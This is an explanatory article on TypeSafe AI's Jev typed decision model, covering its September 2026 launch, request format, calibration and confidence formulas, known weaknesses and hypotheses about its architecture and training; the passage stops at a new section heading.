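# TypeSafe's Jev decision model: its launch in September 2026, how it works and who adopted it

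## The company, the launch and the terms needed

Jev is a commercial AI model that makes decisions instead of writing text. A program sends it data and a question with a fixed set of allowed answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe AI, a startup in San Francisco, released it in early access on September 15, 2026. It drew attention because companies had been using large language models, the text-writing systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, for the same job, and Jev cost a fraction of what many of them did. *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit* (Shao, 2026) describes programmers' demonstrations of Jev sorting email, spotting writing mistakes and playing games. OpenAI had released a competing product by October 6.

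TypeSafe calls Jev a System One model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. Researchers mostly use the term "typed decision model". "Typed" is used in its programming sense, meaning that the caller sets in advance the form the answer must take, such as one item from a list or a number between 0 and 1. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an academic audit of these models, pairs Jev with Laya, another model of this kind. Anyone can download Laya's weights, while Jev is available only as a paid online service.

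### TypeSafe AI

Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded the company in 2024. According to the speaker profile in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Almeida is chief executive, Gafni chief technology officer and Sheng chief operating officer. Gafni previously founded Ravel, which applied AI to DNA sequencing. Sheng had been a research engineer at Meta, where her projects included the News Feed.

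Almeida's history attracted most of the press attention. He joined OpenAI in 2020 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer what it learns to write. He also worked on InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that preceded ChatGPT. Some coverage overstates his role in RLHF. *OpenAI前研究员创办TypeSafe AI，推出非大语言模型Jev，速度提升200倍* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, credits him with proposing the method, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published it in 2017, three years before he arrived. AI Engineer says he "helped develop" it, which is about right.

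The company then spent two years in stealth, with no public product. A TypeSafe job notice from that period, *Platform Engineer*, describes a small team from OpenAI, Google Brain and Meta that had been at work since mid-2024. In 2024, Amazon's cloud division picked the startup for an accelerator programme that offered each of its 80 companies up to $1 million in computing credits. More than 4,700 companies had applied. When TypeSafe came out of stealth, it announced both the model and a $40 million seed round led by the venture capital firm DCVC.

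Jev is named after the Jevons paradox, according to 虎嗅网. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. TypeSafe is betting that as machine judgment gets cheaper, ordinary software will likewise use it for a great many tiny decisions.

### From early access to open sign-up

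Jev probably launched on September 15, 2026, though sources differ by a day. The company's announcement, Almeida's *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), is dated September 14. However, *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of the early research, dates the start of early access to September 15, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) lists the announcement as published that day. Daws (2026) reported the launch on the morning of September 16 in *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic*.

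In Bloomberg's October 9 report, relayed by 潘 in *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, Almeida said that a viral launch video attracted executives, developers and investors, and that their interest led directly to the $870 million round TypeSafe closed that month. The same report is the source for the figure of more than a million users within days, which 杨 (2026) also repeats in *决策模型 Jev 爆火，开发商 TypeSafe AI 估值已达 75 亿美元*. Neither article defines a user. The figure is hard to reconcile with a waitlist that lasted most of the first week, unless it includes people who arrived after the waitlist ended or who used Jev through another company's service.

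TypeSafe AI's home page still had a button for joining the waitlist on Friday, September 18, but the company removed the waitlist over the following weekend. DoNews' *Jev宣布全面开放，所有用户送1.2亿token*, a brief item time-stamped 10:12 p.m. on September 21, reported that Jev had "just now" opened to everyone, with a $5 credit for each registered user. But the site that ran 潘's article had already carried a headline about the full opening at 11:11 that morning. That was 8:11 p.m. on September 20 in San Francisco, so the opening date is September 20 in California and September 21 in China. *What Is Jev?* (Karo, 2026), a newsletter post of September 21, also mentions the $5 credit. At Jev's price of $0.042 per million tokens (the units of text by which such services charge), the credit covers about 120 million tokens.

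### What a program needs from a model

For decades, mail programs have detected spam with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. The classifier estimates how likely a message is to be spam, and the mail program moves the message to the junk folder if the estimate passes a threshold, a cut-off that the developers choose. These older classifiers are cheap and fast, but Shao notes that they are inflexible. They capture little of a text's meaning, and building one takes technical skill.

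A large language model avoids these problems. The developer describes the categories in ordinary sentences, and the same model can sort email or contracts if given different instructions. But it replies in text, which is awkward for a program to handle.

One difficulty is that generating text costs money and takes time. A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, and its provider charges for them. Output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens, according to Almeida. The model also produces them one at a time, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* points out that each needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the calculation through the network. If the model answers a yes-or-no question with a twenty-token sentence, the program waits for twenty passes to get one bit of information.

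When a language model replies in a sentence, the program has to extract the answer. "Yes, this looks like spam" and "I'd flag this one" mean the same to a person, but code has to turn both into the same value before it can act. Deutscher (2026), in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*, says Jev lets developers skip this conversion and the code for it. This advantage is limited because developers can tell a language model to reply in a fixed format. Almeida acknowledges in his own comparison that generated text can contain structured values, but he argues that software must still parse and validate each reply because free text doesn't guarantee the format.

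Above all, the program lacks a usable probability. A reply of "spam" doesn't show whether the case was obvious or uncertain. The program can prompt the model for a confidence estimate, but the model writes that number the same way it writes any other text, and Almeida says such estimates tend to be overconfident and inconsistent. A more careful developer can use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token at every step to reconstruct a probability for each allowed answer. This takes some care because "spam", "Spam" and "This is spam" all begin with different tokens, and the developer has to decide which of them count.

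A typed decision model outputs only those probabilities, in a single pass. For the message above, it might give 0.93 for spam and 0.07 for not spam. The numbers cover every option and add up to 1, so researchers call them a probability distribution over the options. The text or data being judged is called the state. The question can ask for a pick from a list, a place on a scale, or a yes or no. For picks and scales, Jev also returns a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that summarises how concentrated the probabilities are. It is high when one option has nearly all the probability and low when several options share it.

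The surrounding program decides what to do with the result. AI Engineer gives an example from TypeSafe's Allie Laabs in which Jev estimates the probability that a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. If the probability falls below the threshold, the program can pass the case to a person or a stronger model, which is called escalation.

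### Calibration

Jev depends on calibration, which is the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right. TypeSafe says it trains Jev for calibration with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. AI Engineer reports that the goal is for answers given a probability of 80% to be correct about 80% of the time.

A model is well calibrated at a probability of 0.9 if 90 of every 100 answers it gives that probability are right. If only 80 are right, the model is overconfident, and the gap between its stated probability and the observed frequency of 0.80 is 0.10.

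The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a tester sorts a model's answers into groups with similar stated probabilities, often ten groups of equal width between 0 and 1. Within each group the tester subtracts the share of right answers from the average stated probability and ignores the sign. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

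ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average stated probability − share right|

A perfect score is 0. The standard reference, *On calibration of modern neural networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017), used the measure and found that neural networks of the time were often badly overconfident even when they were accurate. *Beyond Calibration* cites this paper.

Because ECE is an average, a low value can hide poor calibration in the answers a program acts on. For example, the 100 answers above could be combined with 300 more, all given at 0.6, of which 180 are right. The gap in the new group is zero, so the ECE for the whole set is 100/400 × 0.10, or 0.025, which looks excellent. But a program that acts only on answers at 0.9 or more uses none of the new group, so its developer, who planned for 10 mistakes in every 100 automatic decisions, still gets 20.

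*Jev-IDS* (2026), a study that uses Jev to detect network attacks, warns that a typed probability is not automatically calibrated. It cites research on police crash reports which found that calibration has to be checked for each model and each task. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested typed decision models and found that a threshold set on clean text did not keep the same error rate on noisy text. It also found that a single typo could reverse a decision with a stated probability of 0.9999.

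### Almeida's case for the product

In the launch post, Almeida writes that models have been better than people at chat for years, "so where is all the automation?" He told Shao that AI had a "massive over-promise under-deliver issue" and that he wanted to avert an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those the field has had before. He had imagined an economy already remade by AI and concluded that nearly all requests to models there would come from code running on its own rather than from people. If he is right, the industry has spent years perfecting the wrong output. In remarks quoted by 虎嗅网, he says the industry has become very good at human language, while computers use a different one.

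TypeSafe AI's manifesto, *Composable AI*, makes the same case about the whole industry. It argues that today's models already know enough to create great economic value, yet most software is still not intelligent in any meaningful way, so the bottleneck must be that the models are hard to build on. It compares them to the first cars, which kept the high seats of horse carriages and sometimes even the whip socket. In a Wall Street Journal interview relayed by 杨 (2026) in *Jev 日处理量达 1 万亿 Token*, Almeida said that software grows in layers, each resting on a stable one below, and that he does not think a chatbot can serve as such a layer.

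In his sharpest complaint, he writes that a model cannot automate a task it can do 95% of the time if it gives no indication of when it is in the other 5%. 杨, citing Bloomberg, reports that he made the same point in October, saying that a model that is Einstein 95% of the time and Mr. Bean for the rest is useless in automation.

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 documents a day to sort and a model that sorts 950 of them correctly. If nothing shows which 50 are wrong, someone who needs them all correct has to reread all 1,000, so the model saves little work. If the model marks 100 documents as doubtful, and those include 45 of the 50 errors, a person can check just those 100 and miss only five errors. This cuts the checking by 90%, even though the model is no more accurate.

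The argument needs more than calibration, though. A model that gave each of those 1,000 answers a probability of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use those probabilities to find the 50 wrong answers. The probabilities also have to vary from case to case and be lower for the wrong answers. Almeida promises something close to this when he writes that with Jev "higher confidence means higher accuracy".

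He also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is too strong a claim. Jev can only choose from the options the caller provides, so it cannot make up categories or return malformed replies. It can still choose the wrong option and give it a high probability.

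## How a request to Jev works: one customer-support ticket

On September 21, 2026, Jevals, a site that publishes independent benchmark results for Jev and similar models, sent Jev a support ticket and recorded the answers. The customer, Priya N., reported that a third payout that week had failed with an error code, although the company's status page showed no problem. Two contractors expected payment by Friday. The program handling the ticket had to determine which team should take it, whether the customer needed a reply that day, how frustrated the customer was and whether the message included a refund request.

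### The request

A request to Jev consists mainly of a state and a set of questions. The state can be plain text or JSON, a common format that stores data in named fields. Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, prints a full request with the exact field names. In that format, with some of the wording shortened, the request for the ticket looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "jev-1.13.0",
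  "state": {
    "ticket": {
      "from": "Priya N.",
      "subject": "Payouts failing again",
      "text": "Third payout this week bounced ..."
    }
  },
  "questions": {
    "team": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Which team should handle this ticket?",
      "criteria": {
        "billing": "Payments, payouts, invoices, refunds",
        "technical": "Bugs, outages, error messages",
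        "account": "Login, access, plan changes",
        "sales": "Pricing, upgrades, new contracts"
      }
    },
    "today": {
      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Does the customer need a reply today?"
    },
    "mood": {
      "type": "score",
      "instructions": "How frustrated is the customer?",
      "criteria": ["Calm", "Mildly annoyed", "Frustrated", "Angry"]
    },
    "refund": {
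      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Is the customer asking for a refund?"
    }
  }
}
```

The example uses all three of Jev's question types. A Choice picks one option from an unordered list, such as the four teams. A Score places the state on an ordered scale whose levels the developer describes in words. A Noul is a yes-or-no question. The name is short for Bernoulli, the mathematician who gave his name to the probability distribution of a single yes-or-no event.

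The descriptions matter for this ticket because it fits two teams. Billing handles payouts, but an error message could equally go to the technical team. A conventional classifier would have learned the boundary between the teams from old labelled tickets. With Jev, the developer defines that boundary in the request and can change it by editing a line.

### The answers and the code that uses them

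Jev returned all four answers together after 0.45 seconds:

| Question | Type | Allowed answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team? | Choice | billing, technical, account, sales | billing, with probability 0.97 |
| Reply needed today? | Noul | yes or no | 0.89 probability of yes |
| How frustrated? | Score | 0 Calm, 1 Mildly annoyed, 2 Frustrated, 3 Angry | 2.34 |
| Refund requested? | Noul | yes or no | 0.07 probability of yes |

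Jevals also ran the questions through Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google language model. Gemini's output contained the same four verdicts, but as a bulleted list without probabilities.

The 2.34 is an average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

score = sum over levels of (level number × probability of that level)

Jev gave "Frustrated" (level 2) a probability of 0.66. The other 0.34 must have gone to "Angry" (level 3), because any other split would produce a lower average. The average is therefore 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34. A single average is convenient for sorting tickets, but it can hide a split between distant levels. A message that Jev rated as equally likely to be calm or angry would score 1.5, between two levels that each had zero probability. Jev also returns the individual probabilities, so a program can check for such cases.

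Jevals shows three lines of code that act on the answers. The comments here give the effect on this ticket:

```js
switch (team) { case "billing": queue(ticket) }  // runs: billing won
if (today > 0.9) replyFirst()                    // does not run: 0.89
tickets.sort(by(mood))                           // sorts using 2.34
```

The ticket goes to billing, and its frustration score determines its place in the queue. It narrowly misses the priority treatment in the second line. That may or may not be a mistake, depending on the day, because a customer with a Friday deadline needs an answer more urgently on Thursday than on Monday. The state contains no date, so Jev could not account for the day.

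A second run might have given a different result, because Jev can give slightly different answers to identical requests. In the experiments in *Beyond Calibration*, repeated answers differed by 0.012 on average, and only 39.1% were exactly the same. A rise from 0.89 to 0.91 would move this ticket to the front. The chosen option changes less often. *Typed Decision Models* cites a study in which 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated the request.

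The first line checks only which team won, so it would send the ticket to billing even if billing had won with 0.30. Copes's own example, a program that handles messages from possible newsletter sponsors, includes a fallback. The program sends the price list only if a Noul gives more than 0.9 for a sponsorship request and a Choice identifies the product as a developer tool, and it leaves all other messages for a person.

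### Several questions in one request

Jev evaluates the questions in a request in parallel, according to the *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation. It evaluates each question against the same state, without using its answers to the others. The company says that extra questions therefore barely affect the response time.

Further questions also add little text, because the program sends the ticket once and each question adds only its own words. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 765 input tokens for requests with 28 Nouls, compared with 559 for text-classification requests with one question. The two groups used different texts, so the difference is only a rough guide to how many tokens 27 more questions add.

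Outside evidence also supports the isolation. *Beyond Calibration* asked ten related questions about each item, first in separate requests and then in one. Combining them shifted the answers by 0.0116 on average, no more than the ordinary variation between repeats. In *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) concluded from about 10,000 calls that the questions share a state but do not affect one another.

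TypeSafe AI recommends splitting a broad judgment into narrow questions, each of which a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds. To assess a startup's pitch, for example, the company suggests separate questions about market size, technical feasibility and how the product differs from others. Ordinary code then combines the results using weights the developer chooses. If priorities change, the developer can adjust the weights without changing the questions.

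The drawback is that nothing forces the answers to agree. Suppose the program also asked whether it is true that the customer does not need a reply today. The answer should be 0.11, because Jev gave 0.89 for yes to the original question, but Jev would calculate it separately and might return a different number. *Beyond Calibration* tested Jev on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, using pairs of sentences and summaries of medical research. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. In 31 pairs, Jev gave both more than 0.5, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted both the statement and its negation. In 22 of those 31 pairs, Jev was already unsure about the statement, giving it a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

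The errors grow when a developer uses several Nouls in place of one Choice. Each text in that experiment had exactly one correct label out of three. When the researchers asked about the labels one at a time, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The same problem could arise with the support ticket if a developer asked "Is this for billing?", "Is this for the technical team?" and so on, then treated the four answers as shares of a whole. A Choice avoids the problem because its probabilities always add up to 1.

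The two formats also give numbers for the same label that differ by 0.09 on average. TypeSafe says in its version 1.13 notes that it does not guarantee that they will match. It explains that a Choice is relative to the listed options while a Noul stands alone, and advises developers not to reuse a threshold from one format in the other.

Isolation also makes follow-up questions awkward. Within a single request, the program can't make the question of why a customer wants a refund depend on whether the customer asked for one. It can ask both questions at once and ignore the second answer if the first is no, or it can wait for the first answer and send another request. Extra questions are cheap, so asking both at once will usually make more sense.

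### How Jev's confidence works

Only a Choice or a Score comes with a confidence, since a Noul's one number already shows how close the case is. Deußer and colleagues attribute this formula to Jev's documentation:

confidence = (K × p_max − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

Here K is the number of options and p_max is the highest probability among them. The confidence is 0 when all options are equally likely, so that p_max is 1/K, and 1 when one option has a probability of 1. Adjusting for K is useful because a top probability of 0.5 is no better than chance with two options but far above chance with fifty.

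With four teams and a top probability of 0.97, the ticket's confidence is (4 × 0.97 − 1) ÷ 3 = 2.88 ÷ 3 = 0.96. The same formula gives (4 × 0.66 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.55, for the frustration question. This is low for an answer that clearly rules out a calm customer, because the formula uses only the highest probability and does not account for the rest going to the neighbouring level.

Another request that Jevals recorded that day shows a near tie. A coding agent, an AI system that edits software and runs commands, was about to run a command that would overwrite the main copy of a project's code. The Choice was whether to run the command, ask a person or block it. Jev gave 0.50 to asking and 0.49 to blocking, which makes the confidence (3 × 0.50 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.25. A developer could still use this low-confidence answer, because Jev gave only 0.01 to running the command and both other options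 stop the agent from going ahead on its own.

The service may not use this formula. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces a sample response from TypeSafe's quick-start page in which a Choice has probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001, and a confidence of 0.596. The formula gives 0.76 for those probabilities.

A calculation based on entropy, a standard measure of how widely probabilities are spread, comes much closer:

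confidence = 1 − H ÷ ln K, where H = −(sum of p × ln p over all options)

This gives 0.594 for the sample, and rounding in the three printed probabilities can account for the remaining difference. One response is not enough to establish which formula Jev uses, and TypeSafe may have changed it. Under the entropy formula, the ticket's confidence would be between 0.88 and 0.90, depending on how the last 0.03 of probability was divided among the other teams. Jevals does not show the confidence Jev returned. A program that acts only above 0.9 would handle the ticket differently under the two formulas, so a developer should base that threshold on values from real responses.

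### Limits, and what version 1.14 changed

At launch, Jev accepted up to 255 options in a Choice and between 2 and 10 levels in a Score. For long lists of options, TypeSafe says Jev first scores each option separately, then makes an explicit choice among them.

Together, the state and the longest question could be up to about 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 words of English. Only one of the 346,010 requests in the study by Deußer and colleagues was too long. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) also reports a limit of 64,000 tokens for the whole request, and says that customers cannot fine-tune Jev, or train it further on their own data. They can change its behaviour only through the state and the wording of the questions.

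Jev took only text until the next release, version 1.14.0. TypeSafe AI's announcement, *Jev*, introduced images, longer inputs and a fourth answer type called `box`, which returns a rectangle marking part of an image. The announcement has no date, but Human Coders News' *TypeSafe AI publie Jev 1.14 avec images, type box et contexte long* (2026) linked to it on October 16. Developers must turn on each feature with a setting the company labels "danger zone", and TypeSafe AI does not vouch for any of the three in live products.

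Two of the original limits were restrictions on the service. TypeSafe AI revealed that version 1.13.0 could always process images, and it now allows them with that version too. It also said that Jev could handle much longer inputs than the service had permitted, but that it had kept the limit because the model becomes less reliable as inputs get longer. The `box` type works only with 1.14.0. The company announced no change to the maximum number of options or levels.

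The new version can affect even developers who want none of these features. A request can name a fixed version, as the ticket's does, or use `jev-latest`, as in Copes' example. TypeSafe AI planned to point `jev-latest` to 1.14.0 a week after the announcement. A program using that name would then get answers from a different model, and a case at 0.89 could cross a threshold even if the code stayed the same. The company said that 1.13.0 would remain available "for a while" and that it intended to give 60 days' warning before formally deprecating it.

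### Whether Jev can hallucinate

In the launch post, Almeida makes two claims about errors. The narrower one is that Jev never makes a type error, an answer outside the form the caller specified. He notes that a single counterexample would disprove this, but says that such an error is mathematically impossible. The available tests are consistent with his claim. Jev answered every request that Deußer and colleagues sent except the overlong one, and all 3,360 calls in *Beyond Calibration* returned a usable answer.

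Jev can still hallucinate in the usual sense of stating something false or unsupported as though it were true, because it can give a wrong option a high probability. This contradicts the broader claim that it "can't hallucinate". Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that when Jev gave an answer a probability of 1.0, it was wrong 2.5% of the time.

A closed list can cause an error. If the developer had left out billing, the probabilities for the other three teams would still have added up to 1, and one of those teams would have received the ticket. Jevals therefore recommends including an "other" option, which lets Jev indicate that nothing else fits, although Jev still has to select it in the right cases.

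The names of the options can also mislead the model. In an early version of their tests, Deußer and colleagues labelled answers with numbers. One question asked which element has atomic number 36, and one of the answers happened to be labelled "36", so they switched to letters. *Beyond Calibration* also cites work by Sun and colleagues showing that a model of this kind can follow an option's name rather than its description. A support team called "technical" could therefore receive tickets that its description assigns to billing.

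### Documented weak spots

TypeSafe publishes a list of known failures for version 1.13 under the heading "jaggedness", a term for uneven performance across tasks that look similarly difficult. Botmonster Tech reports from the documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Deußer and colleagues also mention problems with numerical precision and with long texts that require close reading or several steps of reasoning. Jev writes no intermediate steps, so it cannot work through a calculation in writing before answering. TypeSafe also describes English as Jev's primary language and expected version 1.14.0 to improve most in other languages.

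Some of these weaknesses affect even a short support ticket. Jev can judge whether Priya N. sounds frustrated, but it is bad at calculating how many hours remain until Friday or checking whether three payouts failed. TypeSafe advises keeping arithmetic in code. The program could look up the failed payouts, calculate the time left before the deadline and add both results to the state. Jev would then only have to judge whether a customer with three failed payouts and, say, six hours left needs a reply today.

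## What is known of Jev's design and training

TypeSafe says it built Jev with a new architecture, a parallel sampler and a new training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). The launch post gives few details of any of them. The sampler, the component that turns a model's internal numbers into output, produces all the answers in one query instead of one token at a time. RLCD aims for "epistemically honest probabilities". *Typed Decision Models* quotes the company's description of Jev as "neither small nor an LLM". TypeSafe has not released the model's weights or disclosed its size, its training data or the reward, the formula that grades answers during training.

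*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) gathers further details from the documentation and the press. TypeSafe makes its own training data, all of it synthetic (machine-generated), Almeida told TechCrunch. Every customer uses the same weights. The company's primer for developers presents RLCD as a way to continue training language models already trained on large amounts of text. Denney and DiGiuseppe infer from this that Jev was developed from such a model, although TypeSafe names none. That would not necessarily contradict "nor an LLM", since the phrase may describe only the finished product, which writes no text.

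### Hume's reconstruction

Two days after the launch, Hume published an account of how Jev probably works. He had sent Jev about 10,000 requests, measuring how response times changed with input length and checking what happened when he reordered the questions. He also drew on TypeSafe's documentation and earlier research.

Hume thinks Jev processes a prompt as a chatbot does but stops before generating a reply. Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. At each layer, the representation of a token takes in information from other tokens, and in a causal transformer it can use only the tokens before it. A chatbot first processes the whole prompt, which is fast because every token is already there and the network can handle them together. It then generates its reply one token at a time, which is slow.

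For the support ticket from Priya N., his design would work like this:

1. The network processes the ticket once. At every layer it stores intermediate results in a key–value cache, a memory that later calculations can use without processing the ticket again.
2. Each of the four questions gets its own branch, containing its instructions and allowed answers. A branch can use the stored results for the ticket but has no access to the other branches. The server can therefore calculate all four at the same time.
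3. Within the branch for the team question, the options interact. The network takes "technical", "account" and "sales" into account before it settles on a probability for "billing".
4. A readout, a small trained function at the end of the network, converts the branch's final representation into one probability per option. Ordinary software then puts the numbers into JSON.

The first step saves a lot of computation when a program asks many questions about a long text. With a state of 1,000 tokens and 50 questions of 40 tokens each, separate requests would process 50 × 1,040 = 52,000 tokens, while sharing the state reduces the total to 1,000 + 50 × 40 = 3,000.

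Hume also suspects that Jev is a sparse mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, which would let TypeSafe run a large model cheaply. He calls this the least certain part of his account. His main argument is that the design would suit the job so well that it would be odd not to use it. He considers the shared computation and the direct probability readout much better supported, but describes the whole reconstruction as "quite speculative".

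### How well later tests support it

The best-supported claim about Jev's design is that it answers each question in isolation. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to Jev for *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a study with preregistered hypotheses. In one experiment, they asked a two-option Choice alone, then alongside up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The extra questions changed the average probability by less than 0.0006.

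Isolated answers don't prove that Jev processes the state only once, because a server could also produce them by running a separate copy of the whole request for each question. Timing is better evidence for sharing. *Typed Decision Models* cites a study of contracts in which asking for 17 labels instead of one raised the median response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds, though the researchers warned that network and server overhead might explain why the difference was so small. Sharing does work in Visual Jev, an independent open model for images. With 32 questions per image, sharing the image's computation made each question 3.4 times as fast as batching the questions without sharing.

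Rajput and colleagues also provide good evidence that the options interact. They gave Jev a text with the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option. The ratio between the probabilities of the first two shifted with every kind of option they added. It would have stayed the same if Jev scored each option separately and then scaled the results to add up to 1. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the ratio. After the researchers removed the ordinary variation between repeated calls, typical shifts multiplied or divided the ratio by between 1.2 and 1.7.

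Their most telling test added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The correct answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. If Jev scored options separately, it would have fallen to about 0.49, because each version of the wrong answer would have received a full share. Results for Kev-4B, an open model that does score options separately, were much closer to what separate scoring predicts.

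The order of the options also affects Jev's answers, which is hard to explain if Jev evaluates each option separately. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 1,700 exam questions with the options in eight different orders. Version 1.13 got 845 questions wrong in the original order and 1,076 wrong in at least one of the eight. It lost considerably fewer of its correct answers when they repeated the original order eight times, so random variation cannot account for the whole increase.

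The interaction seems to help Jev choose. When Rajput and colleagues replaced the Choice with one Noul per option, adding options no longer changed the ratios, but picking the option with the highest probability of yes was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than using the Choice. But Hume's third step may not apply to a Score. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev judges each level of a Score by its wording alone, without considering its number or the neighbouring levels.

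There is much less evidence about the underlying network. Denney and DiGiuseppe examined 495,943 responses and found nothing that could distinguish a new architecture from an ordinary language model with a restricted output. They list an encoder, a decoder and a diffusion model as possibilities. A decoder is the causal kind that Hume describes, while tokens in an encoder can use the text on both sides of them. The open model Laya provides much the same interface with an encoder, so Jev's interface is not enough to determine which kind of network it uses.

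Denney and DiGiuseppe suggest two further checks but ran neither. If the token counts that Jev reports exactly match those of a known family of language models, Jev may come from that family. If its mistakes match one language model's unusually often, that model may have been used to train Jev. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) evaluated a later release, version 1.14.0, also without access to the architecture or training procedure.

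The responses do show how Jev calculates its confidence. Hume also proposed that the model learns only the probabilities and that the service derives the confidence from them. TypeSafe now documents formulas for this. For a Choice, the formula is based on the highest probability. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that it reproduced the returned values to within 0.01 in every case where they could recover the probability before rounding adjustments. By this formula, Priya's team question has a confidence of about 0.96. The entropy formula that fits TypeSafe's sample response does not describe these live results.

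A Score uses a different formula that does take account of neighbouring levels:

confidence = 1 − (average distance from the most likely level ÷ average distance from the middle if all levels were equally likely)

Any negative result becomes 0. For the question about Priya's frustration, the average distance is 0.34, because Jev gave a probability of 0.34 to a level one step from the most likely. With four equally likely levels, the average distance from the middle is 1. The confidence is therefore about 0.66, higher than the 0.55 that the Choice formula gives.

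### How training can reward accurate probabilities

Almeida argues for RLCD on the grounds that the established training methods were never meant to produce good probabilities. In 虎嗅网's *Typesafe发布Jev* (2026), an interview in Chinese, he says that RLHF pushes a model towards the answer people most want to hear, which distorts its probabilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the other common method, grades answers that a program can check, such as mathematical proofs, and he considers it suitable only for such tasks. He says TypeSafe avoids training on customers' requests because most of them concern a few common tasks, and training on them would make the model generalise less well. He concedes that Jev's calibration still has clear room for improvement.

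Some evidence supports his complaint about chat training. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where the expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. But they also cite work by Kadavath and colleagues in which a temperature adjustment largely corrected this kind of error without retraining. The adjustment divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number, which can make its probabilities less extreme.

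A developer who does want to train for honest probabilities can use a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with what turned out to be true. The Brier score is a simple one. Suppose a model gives a probability p that a customer wants a refund. Its loss is (1 − p)² if the customer does and p² if not. If a share q of customers who write such messages want a refund, the average loss over many of them is:

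expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying this out and regrouping gives:

expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can change only p, and the loss is lowest when p = q. If 80% of the customers want a refund, a probability of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a probability of 1 and 0.25 for a probability of 0.5.

The squares are essential. If the loss were the unsquared distance between p and the outcome, the expected loss in this example would be 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p, or 0.8 − 0.6p. That is lowest at p = 1, so training would push the model to assign a probability of 1 to something that is true only four times in five.

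Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a report on an open family of decision models, applies the strict definition to its own reward. The Brier score is strictly proper. For a question with several options, its loss is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

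A model also gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score if it can tell easy cases from hard ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents with 50 errors, giving every answer a probability of 0.95 produces an average loss of 0.0475. If the model instead marks 100 documents as doubtful, and 45 of the errors are among them, the probabilities that match its accuracy are 0.55 for those answers and about 0.994 for the other 900. With these probabilities, the average loss falls to about 0.030, although the number of errors is the same.

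*Typed Decision Models* reports that at least two open imitations, this-that-model-1.0 and JevLite, combine the Brier score with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the right answer. TypeSafe has not said whether Jev's reward includes either measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) analyses RLCD as training on a proper scoring rule, but acknowledges that the full procedure is proprietary. This reading is a reasonable inference from the method's name and stated aim.

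Other developers have written their own versions of RLCD. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes the recipe released with Laya. The training program adds random noise to the model's scores for the options, producing several slightly different sets of probabilities. It grades each set with a combination of scoring rules, then adjusts the model towards the sets that did better than average. For ordered scales, one of the rules penalizes probability more heavily the further it is from the correct level. The recipe also includes a cross-entropy term with a fixed weight, but the term based on the graded sets grows as training reduces the noise, and gradually dominates.

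It is unclear how much RLCD adds to ordinary training. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which describes another open family, adapts a similar recipe with four random variations per example. It states that RLCD's own contribution was not measured, because no otherwise identical models were trained with cross-entropy alone. In another study, which *Typed Decision Models* cites, a third party's version of RLCD raised a small language model's score on a text-labelling measure by about eight points, but moving to a larger model without such training raised it more. These results cannot show how well TypeSafe's own method works.

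### Reading probabilities from an ordinary language model

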